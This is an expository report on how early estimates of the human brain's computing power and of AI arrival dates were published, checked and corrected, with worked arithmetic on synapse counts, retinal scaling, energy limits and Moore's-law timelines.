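# How Early Back-of-Envelope Arguments About AI Were Checked: Brain Power, Takeoff Speed and Physical Limits

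## The estimates, the places they were posted and the ways they could fail

A back-of-envelope estimate multiplies or divides a few rough figures to get an answer accurate to about a factor of ten. From the late 1980s to the late 2000s, a small circle of engineers, computer scientists, economists and philosophers used such estimates to argue about artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any that existed at the time. Few academic journals would publish work on the subject, so most of the arguments appeared on newsgroups, mailing lists, newsletters and personal web pages, where a writer could share a figure on the day they worked it out.

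Writers usually estimated how much computing a mind needs by counting nerve cells or the connections between them and multiplying by a rate of activity. This gave a number of operations per second, which is loosely a count of elementary computing steps. They used growth equations and past trends to estimate how fast machine intelligence could grow once it came near the human level, and they gave the answer as a date or as a doubling time, the time a quantity that grows exponentially takes to double. They estimated how far that growth could go before physics stopped it by considering the speed of light, waste heat and the least energy a computing step can use.

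The estimates built on one another. Anyone predicting when human-level machines would arrive had to start from an estimate of how much computing power such machines would need, so a mistake in an early figure could carry over into many later ones.

### The writers

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power by comparing nerve tissue with computer-vision programs, and presented the comparison to general readers in the book *Mind Children* (1988). Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, estimated it from the brain's energy supply. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) compared the result with those from two other methods to see whether they agreed.

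Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the word "singularity" with a 1993 essay that predicted when superhuman intelligence would arrive. Robin Hanson, an economist who later taught at George Mason University, examined what was possible under growth theory. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and popular author, projected long-term trends in past progress into the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, published the first version of the web essay "Staring into the Singularity" at seventeen. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates it to November 1996. In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research charity.

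The people who wrote about physical limits were interested in very small or very large machines. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that nanotechnology would one day build devices, including computers, atom by atom. Anders Sandberg, who trained in computational neuroscience, worked out what a computer the size of a planet could do, and Robert Bradbury, a programmer and biotechnology entrepreneur, went on to consider computers that would enclose a star. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the London School of Economics and later at Oxford, wrote about the hardware that a superhuman intelligence would need.

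These people read one another's work. Merkle thanks five colleagues, including Drexler and Moravec, for comments on his article, and Timelines Wiki lists Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky among the first contributors to a blog that opened in 2006. These connections helped with checking because an author could reach the few people who knew the subject, but they probably also meant that assumptions the whole group shared met little resistance.

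### Where they posted, and who read a text first

Anyone with server space could publish a personal web essay without outside approval, and could change it later without notice. A later copy of Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, for example, carries the version number 1.2.5. An author could correct a wrong figure quickly, but a reader who had already copied the old figure would not learn of the correction.

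Objections came quickly on the Extropians email list. The list was run by the Extropy Institute, an organisation that promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, and More (2000), in *What is appropriate to the Extropians email list*, dates it to 1991. In the early years only institute members and other paying subscribers could take part, and Burch (1998), in *META* (the list's heading for posts about itself), recalled that most of them knew each other outside the list. The list dropped its fee in about 1995, and strangers joined. In May 1998 More (1998), in *META*, announced a second list for members only and kept the main one open to everyone, including "anti-Extropian" readers. Nobody screened posts before they went out. Russell (2000), the institute's operations officer, described its lists in *Re* as "free and unmoderated", although by then newcomers had to supply a telephone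 number and a home address.

The rules that existed were about manners. McFadzean (1996), in *Re*, reproduced the message sent to new subscribers, which described a "private legal code", a judge for insults and an adjudicator for appeals. Burch's rules, from two years later, set out a complaints procedure with an appeal panel. Neither document contains a rule about checking a figure or withdrawing a wrong one. The welcome message did discourage "debating the basics", and it recommended *Engines of Creation* and *Mind Children* as reading. But its examples of basics are political and ethical (socialised medicine, dying a natural death at sixty), and technical disputes seem to have been welcome, so the message probably did not shield the numbers in those books from challenge.

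Yudkowsky started a separate list, SL4, in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on a scale that ranks future technologies by how startling they are. Subscribers could post, under moderation. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over repeating the basics. A moderator enforcing this focus can keep a discussion from going in circles, but has no particular duty to check the calculations in it.

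The newsgroup sci.nanotech screened posts more strictly. Newsgroups were public discussion boards that passed from server to server over a network called Usenet, and anybcould submit a message to one. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. J. Storrs “Josh” Hall*, the scientist J. Storrs Hall founded sci.nanotech and moderated it for a decade. In a moderated group, according to the guide *moderated ng faq*, the software emails each submission to a moderator, who decides whether to post it. A moderator therefore read every text first, though not necessarily to check its claims. At sci.physics.research, a moderated group for physicists, the stated purpose of moderation was to make sure that articles met the charter, the group's statement of what belonged there.

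Hall also reposted material from elsewhere, and numbers could be garbled in the copying. In April 1989 Hall reposted *Foresight Update No 4* (1988), the newsletter of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded to prepare for nanotechnology. Hall warned that the text came from a Macintosh file and that any errors were the moderator's own. The superscripts had been lost. An article by Merkle on human memory cites an old figure of 10^20 bits for the nerve impulses of a lifetime. In the newsgroup this became "1020 bits", which is too small by seventeen orders of magnitude, though a reader who knew the subject would have corrected it without thinking.

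*Foresight Update* had an editor, Peterson, who considered outside letters and opinion pieces and reserved the right to edit them. The same text could pass through several of these channels. Merkle's 1989 article went to colleagues for comment, then to Hall, who approved it for the newsgroup, and it was due to appear in the newsletter's sixth issue. That was a lot of reading by the standards of the time and place, though most of the readers we can name were sympathetic to the project.

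The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, backed the blog Overcoming Bias, which started in 2006. According to its founding page, anyone could comment on most posts, but the blog was "selective about who can post". Would-be authors sent Hanson a link to an essay published elsewhere, and the editors also moderated posts. According to the blog's *About* page, a few dozen people wrote for it, Hanson and Yudkowsky most of all, until Yudkowsky left for a sister site, Less Wrong, in 2009. Objections appeared directly beneath a post, where the next reader would see them. The blog's later rules limited comments to under 500 words, enough to point out a mistake but rather short for a rival derivation.

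The *Journal of Transhumanism* was the only one of these places that used academic referees. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded it in early 1998. *ANNOUNCEMENT* (Bostrom, 1998) presented the first issue on 23 March of that year, with a paper by Moravec that had arrived the previous December. Any scholar could submit. In October the new chief editor, Hanson, recruited referees on the Extropians list with *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism* (Hanson, 1998). Volunteers sent a paragraph on their expertise, and the slowest evaluation up to then had taken three weeks. The journal was later renamed the Journal of Evolution and Technology, and its contents page (Journal of Evolution and Technology, 2003) lists Moravec, Hanson, Sandberg and Bostrom among the contributors to the first nine volumes.

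Authors, editors and referees therefore came largely from one pool, as they do in many small fields. The refereeing still seems to have been more than a formality, judging by two accounts from the journal's own people. Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History* (the journal has since changed its name again) gives an acceptance rate of roughly 20 per cent over the years. Blackford (2014), in *Transhumanism and The Journal of Evolution and Technology*, describes review standards like those of established journals and a greater willingness to publish speculative work.

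### How a product of rough figures behaves

Suppose someone wants to estimate how many hours in total the people of a large city spend waiting for lifts each day. Nobody keeps that statistic, so they break it into quantities that are easier to guess: 10,000 lifts, 200 trips per lift per day, 2 passengers per trip and a 30-second wait per passenger. Multiplying these gives 120 million seconds, or about 33,000 hours.

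Now let each of the four guesses be uncertain by a factor of three, so that the true value could be three times higher or three times lower. Errors in a product multiply. They are easier to follow on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication turns into addition and every guess contributes an uncertainty of log 3, about 0.48. If the four errors are independent, some push the answer up while others push it down, and they partly cancel. The uncertainty of the sum then grows with the square root of the number of guesses:

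√4 × log 3 = 2 × log 3 = log 9

The answer is uncertain by a factor of nine in either direction, so it ranges from about 3,700 to 300,000 hours. If the true value of each guess lies within a factor of three about two times in three, the true total lies within a factor of nine about as often. Strictly, this holds when the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Four quite poor guesses therefore still give an answer good to an order of magnitude, which is why physicists think so highly of the method.

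That result depends on the four errors being independent. If they are all in the same direction, they don't cancel, and the answer is off by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The true total could be as low as 400 hours or as high as 2.7 million. For *k* guesses, each uncertain by a factor *f*, the combined factor is *f* to the power √*k* when the errors are independent and *f* to the power *k* when they are all in the same direction.

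Errors don't often all fall on the same side by chance. With four independent errors, each as likely to be high as low, this happens one time in eight, and even then they are seldom all at full size. A common cause can easily push them all the same way. An estimator who made every observation in the business district at nine in the morning would overstate the number of lifts, the trips, the passengers and the wait. Wanting a large answer can have the same effect without any dishonesty, because each guess involves some judgement and the judgements can all lean the same way.

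Authors sometimes skew their inputs on purpose. Merkle chose a small size for one part of the nerve fibre because this tends to overstate the brain's power, and presented the result as an upper bound. This is sound practice as long as nobody later quotes the bound as a best guess.

### Four kinds of error and four fates

If an author says an estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten and it turns out to be off by a factor of five, this report does not count that as an error. There are four kinds of error, and the example of the lifts can illustrate all of them.

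- A slip is an error of arithmetic, units, sign or transcription. The estimator divides 120 million seconds by 60 and calls the result hours.
- A wrong input is a mistaken or outdated figure in a correct calculation. The number of lifts comes from a register thirty years old.
- A wrong model is a formula that does not describe the thing calculated. To predict the waiting after half the lifts close, the estimator keeps the wait at 30 seconds, although queues would lengthen.
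- A wrong inference draws from a sound number a conclusion that does not follow. The city loses 33,000 hours a day to lifts, therefore instant lifts would add 33,000 hours of paid work.

An attentive reader can often find a slip by checking the calculation in the text. Finding the other kinds of error usually requires knowledge from outside the calculation. Recalculating won't reveal a wrong inference, because the number is right. A single estimate may contain several errors, which may offset one another.

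What happened to an estimate after publication is separate from whether it was right. An estimate counts as corrected by its author if the author published a new figure or withdrew the old one, even if someone else first noticed the problem. It counts as corrected by others if someone else published a repair that the author never adopted. It counts as disputed if someone objected in public and the argument ended without agreement, which can happen to a good estimate too. It counts as left standing, whether it was right or wrong, if there was no such dispute and nobody corrected or withdrew it.

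This account of what happened to the estimates relies on the public record, which is incomplete. Comments on a draft leave no trace there beyond a line of thanks, and some readers surely sent corrections by private email, so an estimate with no recorded objections may still have had critics.

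## How much computing the human brain does

Between 1989 and 1999, Merkle, Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil each published estimates of the human brain's computing power. These ranged from about 10^12 to about 10^17 operations per second, a hundred-thousand-fold difference. They were made by counting the signals that nerve cells exchange, scaling up an estimate for the retina, or dividing the brain's energy supply by the energy each signal uses.

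### Counting synapses

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send brief electrical pulses called spikes. Each spike travels along a fibre (the axon) to junctions with other neurons (synapses). The counting method treats each arrival of a spike at a synapse as one unit of computing. The total per second is the number of neurons, times the number of synapses per neuron, times the average number of spikes each neuron sends per second.

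Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses for each, and 100 spikes per second (100 hertz, or Hz), and supposed that each signal carries about 5 bits:

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

He wrote the result as 10^17 "ops". The rounding is fair, since 2.5 × 10^17 is closer to 10^17 than to 10^18 on a logarithmic scale. The unit is more doubtful. Multiplying signals per second by bits per signal gives bits per second, but a computer adds two five-bit numbers in one operation, not five. Counting each signal as one operation gives a total of 5 × 10^16. The difference is a factor of five, which is tolerable in an estimate of this kind.

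Bostrom offered the figure as an upper limit. He wrote that the true value might be much lower because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. In a note, he considered using a finer time step, which would have raised the estimate tenfold, but decided against it because his other inputs already seemed too high.

Kurzweil used fewer synapses and a higher rate. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes the calculation from Kurzweil's 1999 book, in which 10^14 synapses each make 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 per second. The rate of 200 may come from the time a synapse takes to reset, which Kurzweil gave as five milliseconds in a 2005 book (1 ÷ 0.005 = 200). But that is the fastest a synapse could work, and the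 calculation should use the average. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil also allowed 1,000 calculations for each event at a synapse, to cover interactions in a neuron's input branches. This gave 10^19 calculations per second for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a personality.

Merkle had similarly multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second in 1989 to get 10^16. Carlsmith quotes several more estimates. In 1990 the engineer Carver Mead multiplied 10^16 synapses by ten pulses per second but gave the result as 10^16 instead of 10^17. Robert Freitas, a writer on nanotechnology, reached only about 10^12 in 1996. He multiplied 10^10 neurons by 1,000 synapses each and ten firings per second, treated the product as bits per second, and divided by 64 because large computers handle 64 bits at a time. Bostrom had multiplied by 5 where Freitas divided by 64, which accounts for a factor of 320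 between their estimates.

Carlsmith points out that such estimates differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they use. Agreement between two of them is weak evidence that counting synapses is a good way to measure how much computing a brain does.

### Scaling up the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from a piece of nerve tissue whose work engineers could already imitate. The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a full image takes 100 million instructions. The retina processes roughly ten images a second, which makes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per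 second). Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 10^8 MIPS = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec offered two cross-checks. The first used Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction. If his estimate for the brain had been 10 million MIPS, a third would have sounded plausible too. The second check used memory. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses hold 10^8 megabytes. Computers have tended to have about one megabyte for each MIPS, so this much memory would correspond to about 100 million MIPS, in line with his estimate. The ratio reflects what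 computer buyers wanted, however, and it is not obvious why a brain should follow it.

Merkle's 1989 article also estimates the brain's computing power from the retina. Like Moravec, he assumed 100 additions per detection, but he repeated them 100 times a second instead of ten, which gives 10^10 operations per second for the retina. He then scaled up to the whole brain by number of neurons instead of size. With 10^8 neurons in the retina and 10^10 to 10^12 in the brain, the ratio is 100 to 10,000, and the brain performs 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. The top of that range equals Moravec's 1998 figure, but only because Merkle's estimate for the retina is ten times Moravec's and his highest ratio of brain to retina is a tenth of Moravec's.

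### Sandberg's correction and Moravec's reply

The journal published comments on Moravec's paper together with his answers. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether computer speed was really what held AI back, without examining the figure of 10^8 MIPS. Sandberg examined that figure in a comment dated 10 March.

Sandberg thought the estimates "fairly robust" overall but had several doubts. MIPS depend heavily on the benchmark and the type of processor, although this matters less for an order-of-magnitude estimate. The retina is a flat, repetitive and highly optimised structure, while the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. He also thought the step from retina to brain was slightly wrong, probably because of a trivial error. He wrote that their volumes were not comparable because the tissues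 differ. By neuron count, the brain (10^11 to 10^12 neurons) is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina (10^8). He concluded that 10^8 MIPS might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small".

The conclusion runs the wrong way. With Sandberg's ratios the calculation becomes

1,000 MIPS × 1,000 to 10,000 = 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS

which is 10 to 100 times *less* than Moravec's result. On this argument 10^8 MIPS was one or two orders of magnitude too large. Sandberg had the size of the discrepancy right and its direction reversed, a slip of sign. His other arguments may have misled him. He had just suggested that the cortex outperforms the retina, and his next paragraph contained an estimate a hundred times above Moravec's, so a sentence saying that the figure was too small would have looked right to him.

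That other estimate used cortical columns, small groups of cells that Sandberg treated as single units. He divided 30 billion cortical neurons into groups of 100 and rounded the result to 10^8 columns. If each column connects to 1 per cent of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 spikes per second they carry 10^16 events per second, and at one instruction per event that is 10^10 MIPS. The unrounded number of columns is 3 × 10^8, and because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, the rounding lowers the answer by a factor of nine.

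Moravec replied on 18 March. He said that his benchmarks usually agreed to within a factor of two, and that he would gladly use another part of the brain if he knew of one with a convincing counterpart in software. He defended scaling by volume by arguing that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, with the same material and energy, so he expected it to maximise computing per unit of volume. He said his figure could be too high if the retina's importance and need to be thin had made it unusually dense in computing, or too low if its need to be transparent had limited its computing. He did not mention that Sandberg's correction was in the wrong direction.

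The result depended heavily on whether the brain and retina were compared by volume or by neuron count. Moravec's own neuron counts, 10^8 for the retina and 10^11 for the brain, give a brain-to-retina ratio of 1,000. His figures work out to 10 instructions per second for each retinal neuron and 1,000 for each neuron in the brain.

Volume would not have given him 100,000 either, because he had the size of the retina wrong. He described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. *Widefield and Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* treats the eye as a sphere 24 millimetres across, with the retina spanning about 243 degrees of its circumference. A cap of that width has an area of

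2π × 12² × (1 − cos 121°) ≈ 1,400 square millimetres

or 14 square centimetres. At Moravec's thickness the retina then fills about 0.7 cubic centimetres, and the brain is some 2,000 times as large. At an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres, which Carlsmith quotes from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, the ratio is about 7,000. (Sarpeshkar's own area, 2,500 square millimetres, is larger than the entire surface of such an eye.) On Moravec's preferred measure, then, the brain needs 2 to 7 million MIPS, and 10^8 was too high by a factor of roughly 15 to 50. This is a wrong input, and Sandberg's ratio covers the corrected value.

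Scaling up from the retina by number of synapses would support the published figure. Carlsmith, who compares several bases for scaling, finds that the brain has 10^5 to 10^6 times as many synapses as the retina, which gives 10^14 to 10^15. Moravec came close to this argument in his reply when he remarked that a neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of fifty smaller ones.

Moravec's figure of 1,000 MIPS for the retina itself is also open to question. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Carlsmith examined two neural networks that researchers had trained to predict the retina's spikes. He estimated that running them for a whole retina would take 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from these networks to a whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 operations per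 second. He treats this as weak evidence because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large, and because reproducing exact spike patterns is harder than extracting the information in an image.

### Dividing the energy supply

Merkle's third method estimates how many signals the brain has enough energy to send. A neuron's membrane stores electric charge, like a capacitor, and a passing spike discharges it. The brain must then use energy to restore the charge. Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and the spike jumps from gap to gap. Merkle calculated the energy used in one jump as follows.

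1. Membrane has a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre. A small gap exposes 30 square micrometres, or 3 × 10^-7 square centimetres, so its capacitance is 3 × 10^-13 farads.
2. The insulated stretch is 500 times as long as the gap but has 250 times less capacitance per unit of area, so it adds twice as much again. The total is 9 × 10^-13 farads.
3. The inside of the cell rests at about −60 millivolts, and the difference in sodium concentration acts like another 50. That makes 110 millivolts, or 0.11 volts.
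4. The energy in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage: ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules.

The brain uses about 25 watts, but Merkle used a figure of 10 because much of that energy does not go into computing. At 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump, 10 watts allows 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. Each step is correct. Using 10 watts instead of 25 lowers the result by a factor of 2.5, but the small gap and the omission of some energy costs raise it. Merkle considered the result a useful upper bound.

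Merkle then had to convert jumps into synapse operations, and this step fails. A person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, which is time for at most 100 synapses in a row, while the signal travels about 100 millimetres. He inferred one synapse per millimetre and so equated one jump with one synapse operation. But an axon branches and feeds many synapses side by side, so their spacing can't be worked out from a single route from the eye to the back of the brain. At one synapse per millimetre, Merkle's own count of 10^15 synapses would require 10^12 metres of axon. Even if the fibres were only a micrometre thick, they would fill nearly 800 litres, and a brain's volume is about 1.5 litres. Synapses must be hundreds of times closer together, so a limit on the distance that spikes travel does not limit synapse operations in the way Merkle supposed.

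Merkle's estimate has held up better than the reasoning behind it. Sandberg returned to the calculation in a later blog post, *Energetics of the brain and AI*, and compared it with one he had heard at a seminar by Karlheinz Meier. Meier estimated that a spike uses 10^-10 joules and that passing a signal across a synapse uses 10^-14. If 10^11 neurons each fire once a second, they use 10 watts, and if 10^15 synapses each receive one signal a second, they use another 10. Those 20 watts are all the power the brain uses, and they support about 10^15 synapse operations per second, half of Merkle's upper limit.

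Meier's energy figures also provide a quick test of the counting estimates. Bostrom's estimate assumes that neurons fire 100 times a second, which would take 1,000 watts for the spikes and 500 for the synapses, about as much as an electric heater uses.

### Later measurements

The neuron count that most authors used until 2009, 100 billion, has no clear origin but is accurate enough for a back-of-envelope estimate. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces published values from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, after which the literature settled on 100 billion around 1991. A new method of counting cells then gave 86 billion, now the standard figure, from four male brains. Goriely calculates that with so small a sample, the average could lie anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five elderly women and got 61 to 73 billion, and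 nobody has explained the gap. On either group's count, 10^11 is too high by a factor of less than two, while the 10^12 at the top of Merkle's and Sandberg's ranges is at least ten times too large.

Synapse counts are less certain. Most estimates Carlsmith found are between 10^14 and 10^15, a range that includes Kurzweil's 10^14, Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 and Merkle's 10^15.

The firing rates that Bostrom and Kurzweil assumed were far too high. Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals that show rates mostly between 0.01 and 10 Hz. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated from the energy spikes use that neurons in the human cortex average 0.16 Hz. Inputs chosen to give a low energy use per spike raised this only to 0.94 Hz, and an average of 1.8 Hz would use more energy than the whole brain consumes. Sandberg's post puts that limit at 3.1 Hz. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 Hz, which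 makes Bostrom's 100 Hz too high by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and Kurzweil's 200 Hz too high by a factor of 200 to 2,000.

The way researchers recorded neurons may partly explain why early estimates assumed firing rates that were too high. Electrodes pick up cells that fire and easily miss those that stay quiet, so a typical rate taken from such recordings would overstate how often neurons fire. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

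The table changes only the firing rate in each count and leaves the author's other inputs alone.

| Estimate | Spikes per second used | Published result, per second | Result at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, synapse count | 10 | 10^16 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Bostrom, in bits | 100 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
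| Sandberg, cortical columns | 100 | 10^16 | 10^13 to 10^14 |

If we also use 86 billion neurons and leave out the 5 bits per signal, Bostrom's count is between 4 × 10^13 and 4 × 10^14 signals per second. He was right to suspect that his inputs were too high. The corrected counts are around Moravec's 10^14, but that figure has its own problems and measures something different.

### What one operation stands for

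In his energy calculation, Merkle counted the total distance, in millimetres, that all the spikes travel. Bostrom counted the bits arriving at synapses, and Kurzweil counted how often connections could act if they were constantly active. Moravec counted the instructions an efficient program would need to do the same job as a group of about a thousand neurons, however the neurons do it. When Sandberg counted spikes, Moravec objected that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

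Estimates of the retina's computing power depend on the definition used. Moravec gave it 10^9 instructions per second, while Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith cites, counted one multiplication per synapse at 12 Hz and got at least 10^10. The gap can be far wider for a manufactured device. Carlsmith imagines someone applying the counting method to a V100, a graphics processor, without knowing how it works. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second, so counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 operations per second. It actually performs about 10^14 arithmetic operations per second, so the count is 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses might overstate the brain's computing power in the same way, but it could also understate it if much of the computation happens inside neurons.

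Simulating the brain's biology requires a different amount of computing. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom discussed Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in fine detail on a computer running at 22.8 × 10^12 operations per second. He estimated that simulating a whole brain in that detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. This fits a million columns, or 10 billion neurons. With the 10^11 neurons he used in his paper, there would be ten million columns, requiring 2.3 × 10^20 operations per second. He gave no column count, so he may have meant only the cortex or dropped a factor of ten.

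Merkle and Bostrom nevertheless put such figures on one scale. Merkle combined his three results into a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. Bostrom took Moravec's 10^14 and his own 10^17 as the two ends of what human-level intelligence requires, then used that range to predict dates. The review *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, published thirty years after Merkle's article, gives the same 10^13 to 10^16 for the brain's raw power. Its next sentence gives 5.52 × 10^16 bits per second for the information in the brain's spikes, without explaining how the two figures relate.

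### Carlsmith's survey and the figures of 2025 and 2026

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and used a single unit of computing, the floating-point operation (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. He asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any task that a human brain can do, given the right software. He chose this question over how many FLOP per second "equal" a brain, which he suggests is like asking how many bricks equal a steel bridge.

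His main estimate adds up the computing needed for each part of the brain's work. About 10^14 to 10^15 synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If each signal takes between 1 FLOP (to add its effect to the receiving neuron) and 100 FLOP (to track how the effect rises and fades, with room to spare), the synapses need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Working out when each neuron fires takes 100 FLOP per second in the simplest model and about a million in a detailed electrical one, so 10^11 neurons also need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He allowed a similar amount for learning and very little for other kinds of signalling.

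Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He found the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones, partly because many neurons appear to carry the same information, but he thought his choice of experts might have favoured low figures. The estimate also depends heavily on counting computation only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP per second, even at one FLOP per update.

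He considered the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit must dissipate, as a ceiling. Sandberg's blog post divides 20 watts by 1.3 × 10^-21 joules to get 1.6 × 10^22 erasures per second, and Carlsmith quotes the same division from a 2016 paper by Sandberg. The energy figure is too low. The limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, which is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. Using the base-ten logarithm of 2 instead of the natural one gives the post's figure of 1.3 × 10^-21. The corrected ceiling is about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second, still well above most of the other estimates.

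Recent estimates have mostly stayed within Carlsmith's range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses his 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, on the grounds that the question has no canonical answer. Counting only spikes at synapses gives the low end, and including what happens inside neurons raises the estimate. The same paper puts each synapse at "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states", but Carlsmith reports the cited measurement as 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish 26 states.

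*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) repeats Kurzweil's mistake. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and by a maximum firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 Hz, which gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second. With average firing rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz, the same formula gives 9 × 10^12 to 9 × 10^14.

Large simulations have not yet settled how much computing the human brain does. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, run on 14,012 graphics processors. That is half the lowest modern estimate of the number of synapses in a human brain. Another team simulated a mouse cortex in more detail, using 7.3 × 10^15 operations per second for 9 million neurons. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need 7 × 10^19 operations per second, or more if the mouse simulation ran slower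 than real time. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, find that memory and the connections between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw speed does. They also report that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful copy would have to include.

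## Turning a computing requirement into a date

An author who has a figure for the computing a mind needs can turn it into a date with two more numbers, the speed of today's computers and its doubling time. The formula is

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(needed ÷ available)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still to come. If a mind needs eight times the speed of today's best machine, three doublings remain, which take four and a half years at 18 months each.

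A mistake in the computing requirement changes the date less than one might expect. A tenfold error moves it by 3.3 doublings, or three to five years at the usual doubling times. The brain estimates of 1989 to 1999 differed by a factor of 100,000, which moves the date by 17 doublings, or 17 to 25 years. A mistake in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so it matters most for distant dates. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of 12 months and it is actually 18, a wait forecast at 20 years will take 30.

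### Bostrom's dates

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He used two doubling times because people have never agreed on the pace of Moore's law, the observation that chips keep doubling in capacity. He gave 18 months as the standard figure and 12 months as the pace in the most recent data. He took Moravec's 10^14 as the lower bound for the requirement and his own estimate, based on a synapse count, as the upper bound.

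| Operations per second needed | Doublings from 1.5 × 10^12 | Date at 12 months | Date at 18 months | Dates Bostrom printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015 and 2024 |

The printed 2008 is a year late, which hardly matters here. The upper pair of dates fits the unrounded product, 2.5 × 10^17, so Bostrom evidently calculated with that. Putting the paper's rounded figure of 10^17 into the formula gives 2014 and 2022 instead.

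A harder problem to explain away is that Bostrom, by his own account, had no good grounds for his upper-bound dates, 2015 and 2024. He wrote that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, which means after 2012. For later dates, he said, a forecaster would have to look at what is physically feasible, but feasibility studies cannot show when a thing will happen.

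The trend held anyway, so Bostrom's dates were good forecasts of hardware. TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by their speed at solving a standard set of equations, listed the American machine Summit at 1.2 × 10^17 operations per second in June 2018 and Japan's Fugaku at 4.2 × 10^17 in June 2020. Fugaku's speed is 18 doublings above Bostrom's starting point, reached in 22 and a half years. That is an average of 15 months per doubling, halfway between his two doubling times.

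### Ten years of postscripts

Bostrom added four postscripts to the paper between 1998 and 2008, making it one of the few forecasts of the period that its author repeatedly reviewed.

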